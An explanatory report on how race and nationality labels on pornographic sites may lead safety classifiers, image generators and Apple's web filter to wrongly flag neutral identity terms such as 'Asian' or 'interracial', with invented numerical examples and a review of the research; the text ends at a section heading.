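# How pornographic web content shapes which identity descriptions safety classifiers flag

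## How a filter comes to treat a word as sexual

Online services use automatic filters to keep sexual material away from people who do not want it, and AI companies use them to stop image generators and chatbots from producing it. Many of these filters are safety classifiers, which are models that score text or images for unwanted content and flag anything that passes a threshold. This content is usually labeled NSFW ("not safe for work"), a term that covers sexual and otherwise explicit material. Simpler filters use a blocklist, a fixed list of words, and block any page, search or prompt that contains one of them.

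These filters sometimes make mistakes with identity terms, which are words that name a group people belong to, such as "Asian", "Black", "gay" or "Latina". Apple's parental controls once blocked every web address containing "Asian", so a search for Asian food failed, as The Independent reported in *Apple’s ‘adult’ filters stop iPhone users Googling the word ‘Asian’*. Pornography is one suspected cause. Pornographic sites sort videos by race, nationality and racial pairing, and the web text and images that companies use to train AI contain much of that material. Filters and image generators may therefore treat neutral identity descriptions as sexual. These are phrases that mention identity but have no sexual content, such as "an interracial couple cooking dinner".

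### The chain from site to flag

The suspicion is right only if pornographic sites label people by race, those labels reach the training data, models learn to associate them with sexual content, and the association is strong enough to make a filter flag a harmless phrase. There is some evidence for each step, but its quality varies.

Chandio, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Flattening Fantasies*, counted 981 categories on xHamster, one of the most visited pornographic sites. Of these, 182 are nationalities and others name racial identities, so the site uses nationality and race as sexual categories. Uploaders choose from the site's fixed list, which attaches the same few words to huge numbers of videos.

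The labels also appear in training data. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) searched LAION-400M, an open collection of about 414 million captioned images from the web. Plain queries such as "Asian", "Indian", "Nigerian" and "Latina" returned images that clearly came from pornographic websites.

Whether models learn the association is harder to settle. *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification* (Wolfe, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tested nine models trained on web images and their captions, using non-sexual photographs of professionals. In eight of the models, pictures of businesswomen were closer to sexual descriptions than pictures of businessmen were. The same difference between women and men appeared in seven models for doctors and in three for scientists. These results concern gender, and further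 work would be needed to show whether they extend to race. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found the same harmful stereotypes in one such model and in a dataset used to train models of that type, which is consistent with the data being the source. A more direct test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the pornographic pages, and compare how it scores identity terms.

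*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built its text moderation model. Earlier versions classified "black women." as hateful with high confidence, and the model could still give a higher sexual score to text containing "her". Neither example shows a racial term being flagged as sexual, since the first was flagged as hateful and the second contains no racial term. The paper attributes these errors to bias in internet data generally and does not single out pornography. None of these works follows a single identity term from a site's menu to a filter's classification.

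### Where a filter can act

A company can put filters at four places in an image generator, and OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a system that used all four.

Filtering starts with the training data. Before training an image generator, the company runs a classifier over the collected images and removes the ones it flags as explicit. If the classifier wrongly flags pictures of some group, the generator learns from fewer pictures of that group, and no error message alerts the company.

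A prompt filter checks the user's request before the system generates anything. DALL·E 3 used text classifiers on the conversation and blocklists in several categories. ChatGPT, which passed requests to the generator, could also refuse or reword them.

Filtering can also happen during generation. When DALL·E 3's image classifier detected a "racy" picture (OpenAI's word for possible nudity or sexual content), the system resubmitted the prompt with a special flag. The generator then steered each step away from images that would trigger the classifier. If the classifier was wrong, the user still got a picture, but a different one than the prompt would otherwise have produced.

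Last comes the output filter, which checks the finished text or image before the user sees it.

By 2026, the checks on prompts and outputs had become more elaborate. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a system in which a language model checks each request against policy, and a second model, trained to reason about intent and the rules, monitors the generator's inputs and outputs. Unlike a word list, such a monitor can take a whole sentence into account, but it may not do so evenly for every group. The card reports results on prompts designed to provoke violations but doesn't report how often the system refuses harmless ones.

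### How a filter reaches its verdict

A blocklist matches letters. If the word is there, the page or prompt fails, whatever else the sentence contains.

A classifier is trained on examples that people have labelled as acceptable or not. Training adjusts the model until its scores agree with the labels. The model then gives each new item a score, commonly between 0 and 1, and the builder picks the threshold above which the system acts. Lowering the threshold catches more sexual material but also more harmless material. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026), which proposes a defence for image generators, describes this trade-off in that setting. For OpenAI's moderation model, Markov and colleagues took a GPT language model already trained on a large body of text and tuned it on labelled examples. Associations from the web can therefore enter through both the early training and the labelled examples.

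Many image filters depend on CLIP, a model that places images and text in one numerical space, so that their similarity can be measured. One half of CLIP turns a picture into a long list of numbers, a vector *u*, and the other half turns a phrase into a vector *v* of the same length. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

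CLIP trains on batches of captioned images, adjusting its image and text encoders so that each image's representation is close to that of its own caption and far from those of the other captions, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). This procedure does not distinguish words that describe an image from words that merely tend to accompany it. If captions on pornographic images often contain "Latina", training moves the representations of the word and the imagery closer together. To classify an image with the trained model, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, compare it with a set of candidate phrases and choose the most probable match.

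The filter that came with Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator, used similarity directly. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from its code that it compared each finished image with 17 stored text vectors, each for a sexual concept and with its own threshold. The filter blacked out any image that was too close to one of them. When the researchers asked for Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15 images, none of them explicit. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman" in the same sentence. The experiment is tiny, but it shows a filter of this design reacting to who is in the picture.

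For DALL·E 3's output classifier, OpenAI kept CLIP's image encoder unchanged and trained a small model on top of it with labelled images. This small model can learn to discount a bad association in CLIP if its training images include some that contradict the association.

### A worked example

How strongly could a harmless word come to signal pornography? The numbers in this example are invented, and chosen to be easy to follow.

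In a hypothetical set of one million web pages, 50,000 (5%) are pornographic and 950,000 are ordinary. An identity term appears on 2% of the pornographic pages (1,000) and 0.01% of the ordinary ones (95). Of the 1,095 pages with the term, 91% are pornographic, even though the term has no sexual meaning and appears on only 2% of pornographic pages.

The same calculation is easier to extend in odds. The odds that a page is pornographic, before looking at its words, are 50,000 to 950,000, or 1 to 19. The term is 200 times likelier on a pornographic page (2% against 0.01%), so its presence multiplies the odds by 200:

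$$\frac{1}{19}\times\frac{0.02}{0.0001}=\frac{200}{19}\approx 10.5$$

Odds of 10.5 to 1 are a probability of 10.5/11.5, which is the 91% again.

Now suppose that the rest of the phrase is about cooking dinner, and that these surrounding words are 20 times likelier on ordinary pages. They divide the odds by 20. That leaves about 0.53 to 1, or roughly 34%, and a filter with its threshold at 50% lets the phrase through. (Multiplying in this way treats the term and the surrounding words as independent within each kind of page. Real classifiers can do better, since they can learn what words mean in combination.)

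If the builder instead trains the classifier on equal numbers of pornographic and ordinary pages, as is natural when the target is rare, the starting odds that a page is pornographic are 1 to 1. The term alone raises the odds to 200 to 1, or 99.5%. The full neutral phrase gives 10 to 1, or 91%, so the classifier now flags the same harmless sentence.

Builders do shift the mix, though not always so far. For one of the training sets behind DALL·E 3's classifier, OpenAI began with 100,000 racy and 100,000 non-racy images. For its text model, Markov and colleagues found sexual content in 1.49% of samples drawn at random from real use, against 25.53% of those that their selection method picked for labelling. Putting their two shares into the invented example gives this:

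| Sexual share of the training set | Term alone | Term with neutral words |
|---|---|---|
| 1.49% (random sample) | 75% | 13% |
| 5% (the invented web) | 91% | 34% |
| 25.53% (selected sample) | 98.6% | 77% |
| 50% (equal halves) | 99.5% | 91% |

There are two reasons not to take the bottom rows as a forecast. First, changing the mix multiplies every item's odds by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. Going from 5% to 50% multiplies the odds by 19, and a builder who also raised the threshold from 50% to 95% would get the same decisions as before. The harm comes from changing the mix without moving the threshold. Second, OpenAI's selection favoured items that the current model already scored high or was unsure about, which include wrongly suspected harmless phrases. Once people label those phrases as harmless, they can serve as counterexamples in training the next version.

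*Leveraging Large-scale Multimedia Datasets to Refine Content Moderation Models* (2022) describes NSFW detection as a task where the data covers sexual material thoroughly but has very little variety among ordinary examples. If those ordinary examples hardly ever mention a group, the term for that group is more strongly associated with sexual content in the training set than it is on the web.

The invented figure of 91% is well above the shares Birhane and colleagues found in LAION-400M. Among captions containing "Latina", 28.2% had a sexual term in the caption or web address; for "Desi", a word for people of South Asian origin, it was 34.1%. These shares are rough, since the list of sexual terms included "hot" and "adult", which also appear in many innocent captions. The example depends mainly on the 200, the ratio between the two kinds of page, which cannot be worked out from their table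 because it covers only three search words and has no figure for captions at large. There is a real but very small count for OpenAI's text model, which wrongly scored "all immigrants." as hateful. Markov and colleagues think this may be because 17 of the 21 training examples with that phrase (81%) were unacceptable.

The example also shows how an overall false positive rate, the share of acceptable items that a classifier wrongly flags, can obscure such an error. Suppose a classifier flags every page that contains the term and makes no other mistakes. It wrongly flags 95 of 950,000 ordinary pages, a false positive rate of only 0.01%, but the rate for ordinary pages that mention the group is 100%. Over-flagging means a higher false positive rate for one group's content than for content in general, so detecting it requires measuring the rate separately for each group. OpenAI cut its racy-image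 classifier's false positive rate on one internal test from 22.3% to 10.4%, but that large improvement could have been equal across groups or could have barely reached some of them.

### Two failures that look the same to the user

Suppose someone asks an image generator for a portrait of a Latina teacher and gets a refusal. The output filter may have wrongly flagged an ordinary picture of a teacher in a classroom, which is called over-flagging. Or the filter may have correctly flagged a picture in which the generator drew her half-undressed. This is called sexualised generation, where the generator produces sexual content from a prompt that did not ask for it.

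The second possibility is plausible. An early version of DALL·E 3 occasionally produced suggestive pictures from a prompt about a person having a picnic in a park. OpenAI saw this across genders, but most noticeably with women. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski and colleagues (2023) also got inappropriate images from Stable Diffusion with prompts that seemed harmless.

Over-flagging and sexualised generation could both come from the same association in the training data, but they need different fixes. Loosening the output filter would help users when it blocks harmless images. When the generator has made a sexual image that nobody requested, a looser filter would deliver it, so the generator has to be fixed instead. Both cases are counted as refusals, so somebody has to look at the blocked images to distinguish them. Prompt filters are easier to judge because they act before there is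 an image, so refusing a neutral description is a false positive.

### Four explanations, and what each predicts

The chain describes a learned association, in which the model picks up a statistical link between an identity term and sexual content without anyone deciding how to treat the word. If this explanation is right, scores should vary by degree and fall as neutral context is added. Related words that nobody would think to put on a list should also score high, and terms that are common in pornography and rare elsewhere should score highest. Better training examples should also reduce the bias. Markov and colleagues tested this for hateful content by adding 69,000 artificial sentences that put both group names and random objects into the same insulting templates, so that "black" in front of "blanket" came with a harmless label. Their accuracy measure for hateful content, on which 1 is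 perfect, rose from 0.417 to 0.551, and the bias shrank but did not disappear.

A hand-made word list works more crudely. It should flag a listed word regardless of context and miss a close synonym that nobody added. Deleting the word from the list should also stop the flagging immediately. However, people may compile a list from statistics or from a model's output, in which case entries that look like manual choices reflect a learned association.

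A classifier can come to treat a word as sexual because the labels it learned from were biased. Markov and colleagues warn that vague instructions make annotators rely on their own judgement. If an annotator finds a picture of an Asian woman more suggestive than one of a white woman in the same pose, the labels will reflect that, and the classifier will learn the difference. If biased labels are the cause, the original labels will already show the disparity, and relabelling the same items under clearer rules will reduce it. Labels can also come from an automated filter. For DALL·E 3's image classifier, OpenAI at first labelled images as unsafe whenever a text filter had flagged the prompt, then cleaned up the data after finding that flagged prompts fairly often produced safe images. If the text filter had over-flagged an identity term, the image classifier would have learned the same mistake,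 though OpenAI does not say whether this happened.

The remaining explanation is deliberate policy. A company may forbid a whole type of request, or knowingly accept many false positives in order to miss little. In that case, there should be a written rule or a chosen setting, the filter should treat different wordings of the same request similarly, and complaints should change nothing until the company changes the policy. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes such a choice. The company set its training-data filters to catch nearly everything violent or sexual, reasoning that a model can learn more later but does not easily forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images broke no rule.

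A strict threshold of this sort can affect one group more than others without mentioning any group. If the classifier has learned to score pictures of one group higher, the threshold blocks more of those pictures and turns a small difference in scores into a large difference in what gets through. The policy and the learned association both contribute to that result, so evidence for one does not rule out the other.

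## Race and nationality as labels on pornographic sites

A model can learn to link "Asian" or "Latina" with pornography only if those words appear more often on pornographic pages than on others. There is good evidence about the pornographic pages, because several teams have counted identity labels on the big adult sites, but none of these teams counted the same words on ordinary pages.

In *Deep tags*, Mazières, Trachman and colleagues (2014) collected the public details of 1,166,278 videos on XNXX and 786,121 on xHamster, the two most popular pornographic video sites in the rankings they used. Uploaders describe their own videos on both sites. XNXX lets them type any keywords they like, and by 2013 they had created more than 70,000. xHamster limits them to a fixed list, which had 92 categories at the time; Chandio and colleagues found 981 in 2024.

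Fixed category menus and free tagging both produce racialized sexual categories, labels that sort videos by race, nationality or the pairing of races. Menus can't be the whole cause, since uploaders on XNXX write such labels without one. Pornhub uses both systems. In *Leveraging Network Analysis and NLP for Intelligent Data Mining*, Sawicki, Bitsikokos and colleagues (2025) found 137 fixed categories and 979,659 free tags on the site, and the popular tags mostly repeat the categories. The strongest pairings of category and tag include "Black" with "black" and "Japanese" with "asian". A page with one of these pairings shows two identity terms, or the same one twice, and all of it can end up in training text.

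None of the ten most frequent labels on XNXX or xHamster named a race or nationality, but identity labels did attract attention. When Mazières and colleagues ranked xHamster's categories by views per video, "Korean", "Arab", "Italian" and "Turkish" were all in the top ten, and the XNXX tags with the most comments per video were "muslim", "hijab" and "arabic". An uploader who wants an audience has a reason to add such a label whenever it could plausibly apply.

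### Labels that appear together

Counting how often two labels share a video is misleading, because a very common label shares videos with everything. Mazières and colleagues therefore compared the real count with the count that chance would produce:

$$s(i,j)=\frac{n(i,j)\,N}{n(i)\,n(j)}$$

Here *n(i)* and *n(j)* are the numbers of videos with label *i* and label *j*, *n(i,j)* is the number with both, and *N* is the total number of videos. If the labels were unrelated, about *n(i)n(j)/N* videos would have both. The measure *s* is *n(i,j)* divided by this expected number.

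On a hypothetical site with 1,000 videos, 50 have the label "Thai", 100 have "Massage" and 400 have "Amateur". Of the 50 Thai videos, 20 also have "Massage" and 20 also have "Amateur". By chance, 5 of the Thai videos would have "Massage", so *s* is 4, and the two labels appear together more often than expected. By chance, 20 would have "Amateur", so *s* is 1, and the overlap is no larger than expected. In the real data, a label for people of short stature appeared with "funny" ten times as often as expected by chance.

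The paper lists the three labels most strongly paired with each of 14 nationality categories on xHamster. Seven of the nationalities are non-European (counting Turkish), and all seven are paired with a broad racial or regional label. This label is "Asian" for Japanese, Thai, Korean, Chinese and Indian, "Arab" for Turkish, and "Latin" for Brazilian. Of the seven European nationalities, only French is paired with such a label, "Arab". The others are mostly paired with labels for age, style or sexual practices, such as "Vintage" for German, Italian and Swedish. None of them has a label meaning "white" or "European" among its top three.

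A page for a Thai video is unusually likely to also contain the word "Asian," while a page for a German video tends not to have a second, broader label. "Asian" therefore appears on pages for many nationalities, which would make it a stronger signal of pornography than the name of any one country, unless it appears just as often on ordinary pages.

Mazières and colleagues also drew the labels as a network and used an algorithm to find groups with many strong links among them. "Thai", "Chinese", "Korean" and "Asian" formed a group of nationalities, while "black" and "ebony" fell into a mixed group with the labels for oral sex and threesomes. This suggests that uploaders treat "black" less as a place of origin than as one element of a scene, but the evidence is weak because it comes from an automatic grouping of fewer than a hundred labels, and the paper doesn't report the strength of these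 particular links.

All *N* videos are pornographic, so these values cannot show how pornography differs from other content. The labels also do not reliably describe the people on screen. Mazières and colleagues point out that a video in a nationality category need not show anyone from that country, so the category is better evidence of how pornography portrays that nationality than of where the performers come from.

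### The unmarked default

People say "male nurse" far more often than "female nurse" because listeners assume a nurse is a woman unless told otherwise. Linguists call the assumed form unmarked. If pornography works the same way, uploaders will mostly name an identity when it differs from what they think viewers expect.

Chandio and colleagues examined the nationality tags on 5,412,529 xHamster videos. They found that 3,547,673 videos (66%) had no nationality tag and 1,841,860 had exactly one. The most common tags were American (450,865 videos), German (215,989) and Japanese (146,914). The researchers read a missing tag as a sign that the uploader considered the performers' origin the default or saw no reason to stress it. Because some uploaders may just not have bothered to add a tag, the researchers also compared the language of the titles.

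They joined all the titles in a nationality group *c* into one long document and scored each word *w* by a standard measure called TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency):

$$\text{TF-IDF}(c,w)=\text{TF}(w\mid c)\cdot\text{IDF}(w)$$

The first factor is how often the group's titles use the word. The second is larger when fewer groups use it. In the usual textbook version it is the logarithm of the number of groups divided by the number that use the word. With 70 groups, a word that appears in 7 of them gets log 10, or about 2.3, and a word that appears in all 70 gets log 1, which is zero. "Maid" scores high for French titles because it is frequent there and rare elsewhere, while "sex" says little about any group. (The version in the study must leave common words some weight, since generic sexual words are among the top scorers for Colombian and Nigerian titles.)

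Each group then has a list of scores, one per word, and the cosine measures how similar two lists are, as it does for CLIP's vectors. The researchers compared each group with random sets of titles of the same size, drawn from the whole collection.

| Nationality tag | Share of all videos | Similarity to random titles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 0.98 |
| American | 8% | 0.93 |
| Canadian | 0.3% | 0.80 |
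| German | 4% | 0.53 |

The 0.98 for untagged videos is high partly because they make up two thirds of the collection. A random sample of the whole collection therefore consists mostly of untagged titles, which naturally resemble other untagged titles. Group size explains the American figure less well, since German videos outnumber Canadian ones by more than ten to one and still score much lower.

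Language explains much of that gap. German and English titles share few words, whatever their subject. Chandio and colleagues name local-language titles as one of two main causes of low scores, along with genres specific to one culture. Nigerian (0.71) and Colombian (0.72) titles score well above German ones, so the scores can't be read as a measure of how exotic uploaders make a group seem. They do support the claim that titles without a nationality read much like American titles. Leaving out the "American" tag therefore removes the least information, although more uploaders choose it than any other.

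The evidence that sites leave the default label unstated is weaker for race, where the default would be "white", than for nationality. *Tagging in 3DXChat animated sex game porn production* (Caetano, 2024) studied the tags on 112 animated videos that players of an online sex game had uploaded to XVideos. Race came up mainly for Black male characters and in interracial scenes, with a few stereotyped tags for Asian and Latin American women. Without these racial tags, Caetano writes, the tagging would look raceless. The sample is small and comes from four channels. *Living in the Hub* (2024), a thesis on Pornhub's categories, gives some evidence against an unstated default, since Pornhub does label whiteness, at least for women. As Sawicki and colleagues summarise the thesis, categories for whiteness sat close to categories for women's bodies, while categories for men's body parts sat close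 to those for non-white groups.

Even a partial default matters for a model, because the model learns only from the words that people write down. Suppose that an invented site has 700 videos of white women and 50 of Latina women, and that uploaders name the women's race in the titles of 2% of the first set and 80% of the second. "Latina" then appears in 40 titles and "white" in 14, even though the site has 14 times as many videos of white women. Ordinary pages further weaken the link between "white" and pornography, since they often use the word for paint, bread and snow. The model also learns from pornography without a racial label, but associates it with general words such as "woman" and "girl".

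For image models such as CLIP, the same habit would leave many pictures of white performers with no racial word attached.

However, ordinary writing also names identity mainly when it departs from a default. A newspaper, for example, is more likely to write "a Black senator" than "a white senator". An identity term is therefore a sign of pornography only if pornography follows this habit more strongly. A researcher interviewed in Erasmus Magazine's *Stereotypes in porn* (2024) thinks it does, saying that pornography makes explicit, even in its titles, what people leave implicit about ethnicity and race in daily life. This is an expert's impression, which a comparison of word counts could test fairly easily.

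Some of the words at risk look more like ordinary vocabulary than identity terms. "Hijab" and "muslim" are among the 20 highest-scoring words in titles with the Saudi tag. In titles with the Indian tag, Chandio and colleagues often found "bhabi", an everyday Hindi word for a sister-in-law. If a model is trained mostly on English, its training data may contain very little ordinary Hindi in Latin letters, so pornographic titles could make up a large share of the examples containing the word. This is also untested.

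### What "interracial" covers

The "interracial" category treats same-race couples as the default, and none of these studies reports a matching label for them. The term literally covers any mixed-race couple, but the category seems to be much narrower in practice.

*Racism and sexism in interracial pornography*, an older content analysis, defined the genre as Black and white. Its coders watched 54 videocassettes and counted 119 white women, 133 Black women, 98 white men and 126 Black men. Both sexes of both races were well represented, so the label "interracial" did not yet refer to one particular pairing, at least on those tapes.

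On Pornhub, the "Interracial" label tends to be associated with Black men. Sawicki and colleagues took the 10,000 most-viewed videos of each year from 2015 to 2024 and looked for categories and tags that occurred together. In 2015, 418 videos in the "Interracial" category, with 765 million views in total, had a tag that Caetano explains is an abbreviation of a phrase about a Black man's genitals. Another tag, formed from the word "black", appeared on 66 of the category's videos in 2015 and 72 in 2016. An algorithm that grouped the 2015 tags by how often they occurred together put "interracial", "black" and both of these tags in the same group.

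The paper gives no total for the category, but the 418 videos set a minimum of about 4% of that year's most-viewed videos. They don't show what share of the category involves other pairings, because the list that contains them favours tags concentrated in few categories. A tag such as "asian", which has its own category, would be unlikely to appear there under "Interracial". Among Caetano's game players, one group for interracial sex named itself after the zebra, which is a small hint that the narrow meaning is widespread.

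In *Gender, Race, and Aggression in Mainstream Pornography*, Shor and Golriz (2019) found that videos with a Black man and a white woman were considerably more likely to have titles suggesting aggression. A model trained on such titles could learn to associate the pairing with violence as well as sex, and a filter for violent content might then flag mentions of it too.

Safety classifiers are probably more likely to associate "interracial" with pornography than they are "Black" or "Japanese", because those two words have many ordinary uses, while "interracial" has few outside writing about marriage, families and demography. If so, a filter would wrongly flag "an interracial couple cooking dinner" more readily than "a Black man cooking dinner". It would wrongly flag "a mixed-race couple cooking dinner", which means much the same as the first phrase, less readily than either if pornographic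 sites seldom use "mixed-race couple".

### What people search for

Uploaders have a reason to choose labels that people search for, so search logs might show whether demand explains the racial labels. The public studies contain little about this.

*Sexual Information Seeking on Web Search Engines* (Spink, Koricich and colleagues, 2004) examines samples of queries from two search engines in February 2001. In 273 sexual queries on AlltheWeb, whose users were mostly European, "Black" made up 1.03% of the words and "Asian" 0.8%. At fewer than two words per query, that is about five uses of "Black" and four of "Asian". No racial term made the list of frequent words in the 178 sexual queries on Alta Vista, whose users were largely American. The study shows that people were adding racial words to sexual searches by 2001, but the numbers are far too small to show how common this was.

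Ogi Ogas and Sai Gaddam had a much larger sample for their book *A Billion Wicked Thoughts*. In a passage quoted in Truthdig's *The Internet and Human Sexuality*, they describe collecting about 400 million searches from the search engine Dogpile between July 2009 and July 2010. Around 55 million were sexual, and these came from roughly two million people, two thirds of them in the United States. They sorted the sexual searches into interests, and the top 35 covered 90% of them. The ten most common, listed in HuffPost's *Top 10 Internet Search Terms About Sex*, include "gay" at 4.7% but no racial interest. The seventh had 2.4%, so any single racial interest must have had a smaller share, though it could still have accounted for up to a million searches. The ranking also depends on how they classified searches that combined a race with a body part or an age.

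*Blurring the lines* (Gane, Watters and colleagues, 2024) analysed the largest log from a pornographic site itself, covering over 27 million searches involving 149 tags. To study what adolescents might come across, the researchers had experts sort the tags into five genres (mainstream, incestuous, underage, aggressive and non-consensual). None of the genres is racial, and the study reports no separate result for identity terms, so it provides no evidence about race.

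The remaining evidence comes from figures that the sites publish about themselves. The Nation's *Can These Pornographers End ‘MILFs,’ ‘Teens,’ and ‘Thugs’?* quotes a survey by Pornhub and the news site Mic, in which "ebony" and "black" were among millennials' 12 favourite genre searches. This is the most direct evidence of racial demand in these sources, but also the hardest to check. Mazières and colleagues call such releases marketing and note that nobody outside the companies can verify them. Saunders (2025), in *Big data on pornhub insights*, argues that the free sites' business depends on turning users' desires into data, so the companies have a commercial interest in how the data looks.

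### Labels written to attract viewers

Uploaders write labels more to attract viewers than to describe the videos accurately. Sawicki and colleagues report that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, uploaders tagged thousands of unrelated videos with the word "coronavirus" to reach a wider audience. Chandio and colleagues tried to limit such tag-spamming by excluding videos with more than one nationality tag, but a video with one false nationality tag would remain. They also found titles that call a well-known performer Muslim although she is Christian. In the animated videos Caetano studied, players often used tags for large penises, although the game gave every male character the same size, apart from one April Fools' joke.

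Wrong labels would be a serious problem for a study of performers, but they matter less for a study of what models learn, since a false "Asian" on a pornographic page links the word to pornography just as a true one does. If uploaders add identity terms to videos that don't call for them, the text links those terms to pornography more strongly than the videos justify. Re-uploading has a similar effect, because users often repost a video with a new title and tags.

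Pornhub removed all content from unverified uploaders at the end of 2020. According to Thompson's *What content did Pornhub remove?*, its library shrank from 14 million videos to 4.7 million within two days. A web crawl from before the removal could contain a different mix of labels from one made a month later, and a count made on the site today may not match the text a given model was trained on.

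The biggest gap in the data is the lack of ordinary pages for comparison. In the invented example of a million web pages, an identity term was 200 times likelier to appear on a pornographic page than on an ordinary one. The xHamster data provide only the pornographic side of such a ratio. The tag "Japanese" is on 2.7% of the videos, close to the 2% in the example. For a ratio of 200, the word would have to appear on about one in 7,400 ordinary pages. It is almost certainly more common than that, given how much people write about Japanese food, cars and films. "Latina" and "interracial" could come much closer to 200, but calculating their ratios would require counting both words on ordinary pages.

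## Apple's web filter and Google's advertising tool

Apple's block on "Asian" applied to iPhones and iPads running iOS 14, the 2020 system software, when the parental setting "Limit Adult Websites" was on. It stopped Google searches for the word because Google puts search terms in the address of the results page. It also blocked whole websites. iDownloadBlog's *iOS 14’s built-in web filter is stymying searches* shows asiancookingmom.com blocked on an iPad.

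Steven Shen, an iOS developer, reported the fault to Apple on 7 December 2019 and got no official reply. AsAmNews' *Apple fixes bug that blocks search term “Asian”* mentions a second public complaint, in February 2020. The press covered the story only after Shen tweeted about it on 3 February 2021. That March, a gunman in Atlanta killed eight people, six of them Asian women, and Gizmodo reported that the filter still treated "Stop Asian Hate" as inappropriate content. AppleInsider's *Apple patches bug that blocked searches for 'Asian' as adult content* says the block was gone from the test version of iOS 14.5 by 30 March, and Apple (2021) released the finished version in April. The company did not answer reporters who asked how the blocked words were chosen.

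### A list or a learned model?

Several outlets tried other words while the block was in place. The table combines results from The Independent, Gizmodo, Engadget and Vice's *Apple’s Adult Content Filter Blocks Anything ‘Asian.’ And ‘Daddy’?*

| Kind of word | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Race, nationality or region | Asian, ebony | Black, white, Arab, Korean, French, Indian, African, European |
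| Other words common in pornography | teen, amateur, mature, redhead, massage, babe | schoolgirl, threesome |

The top row is roughly what a learned association between words and pornography would produce. "Black", "white" and "French" have many ordinary uses, which weaken their link with pornography, while "ebony" has few. "Asian" has many too, but pornographic sites use it for many nationalities, including Korean.

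The bottom row is harder to explain. "Threesome" has almost no innocent use, so a model should score it near the top, and somebody writing a list by hand would surely think of it before "massage". Vice noticed that the blocked words were among the most popular searches on Pornhub. If an employee had copied a list of such searches, the filter would be a hand-made list based on pornography search statistics. That would explain why it blocked "ebony" and "massage", though it would still be strange to omit "threesome".

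The best evidence against Apple's filter being a plain word list is that it made an exception for restaurants. Engadget found that the filter blocked "Asian cuisine", "Asian politics" and "Asian hairstyles" but allowed "Asian restaurants". The Verge's *Apple blocked some searches with the word ‘Asian’* reports the same exception on iOS but not on the Mac, where the filter also blocked "Asian restaurants". A simple word match can't produce this difference unless somebody wrote an exception into the iOS filter and not the Mac's.

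Gizmodo lists "Asian restaurants near me" among the searches that Apple's filter blocked. In *iPhone's Adult Content Filter Blocks Anything "Asian"*, the developer Michael Tsai (2021) concluded that the word "Asian" in the web address seemed to trigger the block. His Bing searches failed along with his Google ones, but Gadgets 360 found that Bing and Yahoo searches went through.

Citizen Lab's *Engrave Danger* (2021) found 1,105 keyword rules in the system that checks engraving requests for Apple products in six regions. These rules treated sexual and racist terms inconsistently, and Apple's public documents did not explain how it had compiled the rules.

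The Mac's web filter, on the other hand, began as a learned model. Silverman, Neeracher and colleagues (2008), in *Latent Semantic Mapping*, a talk to outside developers, explained how it worked. Apple's engineers gathered about 7,000 web pages, mostly by hand, and sorted them into explicit and legitimate. The software counted how often each word appeared on each page, weighted the counts, and arranged them in a large table *W*, with a row for every word and a column for every page. A standard piece of linear algebra, the singular value decomposition, then compressed the table:

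$$W\approx U\,S\,V^{T}$$

In the compressed version, *U* gives each word a position in a space with few dimensions, *V* does the same for each page, and *S* sets the scale of each dimension. Words that tend to appear with the same other words end up close together. The filter kept two reference points, the average position of the explicit pages and the average position of the legitimate ones. It placed each new page in the same space and blocked it if it was closer to the explicit point. The method ignored word order.

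An early version of Apple's filter blocked Wikipedia's page about Barbie. It had learned to treat "doll" and "dolls" as sexual because the words were much more frequent on the explicit training pages than on the legitimate ones. The engineers fixed the error by adding legitimate pages about toys. The filter could have made the same error with "Asian" if the legitimate pages included little about Asian food, politics or history.

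Bellegarda, Neeracher and Silverman explained in a later talk, also titled *Latent Semantic Mapping* (2011), why parental controls should not just look for words like "sex". They said the model could use the surrounding words, so "sex" near "toys" would count against a page and "sex" near "education" would not. Yet The Independent reports that the filter in iOS 12, released in 2018, blocked "sex education". Either the iPhone did not use this model, or it gave the model too little text.

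Too little text would also explain why a learned model could look much like a word list. A web page contains hundreds of words, which can outweigh a suspicious one, while the address of a search may contain only two that matter. In an invented example, a filter starts at even odds that a page is explicit and blocks it if the probability rises above 50%. "Asian" multiplies the odds by 30, "food" divides them by 10 and "restaurants" divides them by 40. The filter would block "Asian food", at 3 to 1 or 75%, but allow "Asian restaurants", at 0.75 to 1 or 43%. Most phrases with "Asian" would be blocked, with occasional unplanned exceptions.

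This explanation fits the reports better than a plain list does, but nobody outside Apple knows whether it is right. *ParentalControlsContentFilter.mm*, part of Apple's published browser software, passes the decision to a private component called WebContentAnalysis. Apple's current documentation, *WebContentFilter*, says that administrators' lists match exact strings of characters in an address, but does not explain how the automatic filter decides. Jamf, which sells software for managing Apple devices, tells its customers that little information is available.

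Someone with an unpatched iPhone could have tested the two explanations by pairing "Asian" with several hundred other words and checking whether the filter allowed the more ordinary ones. The published tests cover only about a dozen pairs, which is too few to distinguish between the explanations.

Apple's fix doesn't show how the filter worked, because users would have seen the same result whether Apple deleted a list entry, retrained a model or added an exception. The filter went on making similar mistakes. In *Content Filter (Built-in: Limit Adult Content)* (2022), a post on Jamf's user forum, an administrator complained that it was blocking "straight", "tube" and "pollen tube". Names of pornographic video sites often end in "tube", so Apple seems to have fixed the word that drew publicity without changing the underlying method.

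Deliberate policy is the least likely of the four explanations for the block on "Asian". No known Apple rule treats the word as adult content, and such a rule would be odd if it left out "Korean". Biased labels are a possible explanation, but nobody outside Apple has seen the labels.

### Searches for "Black girls"

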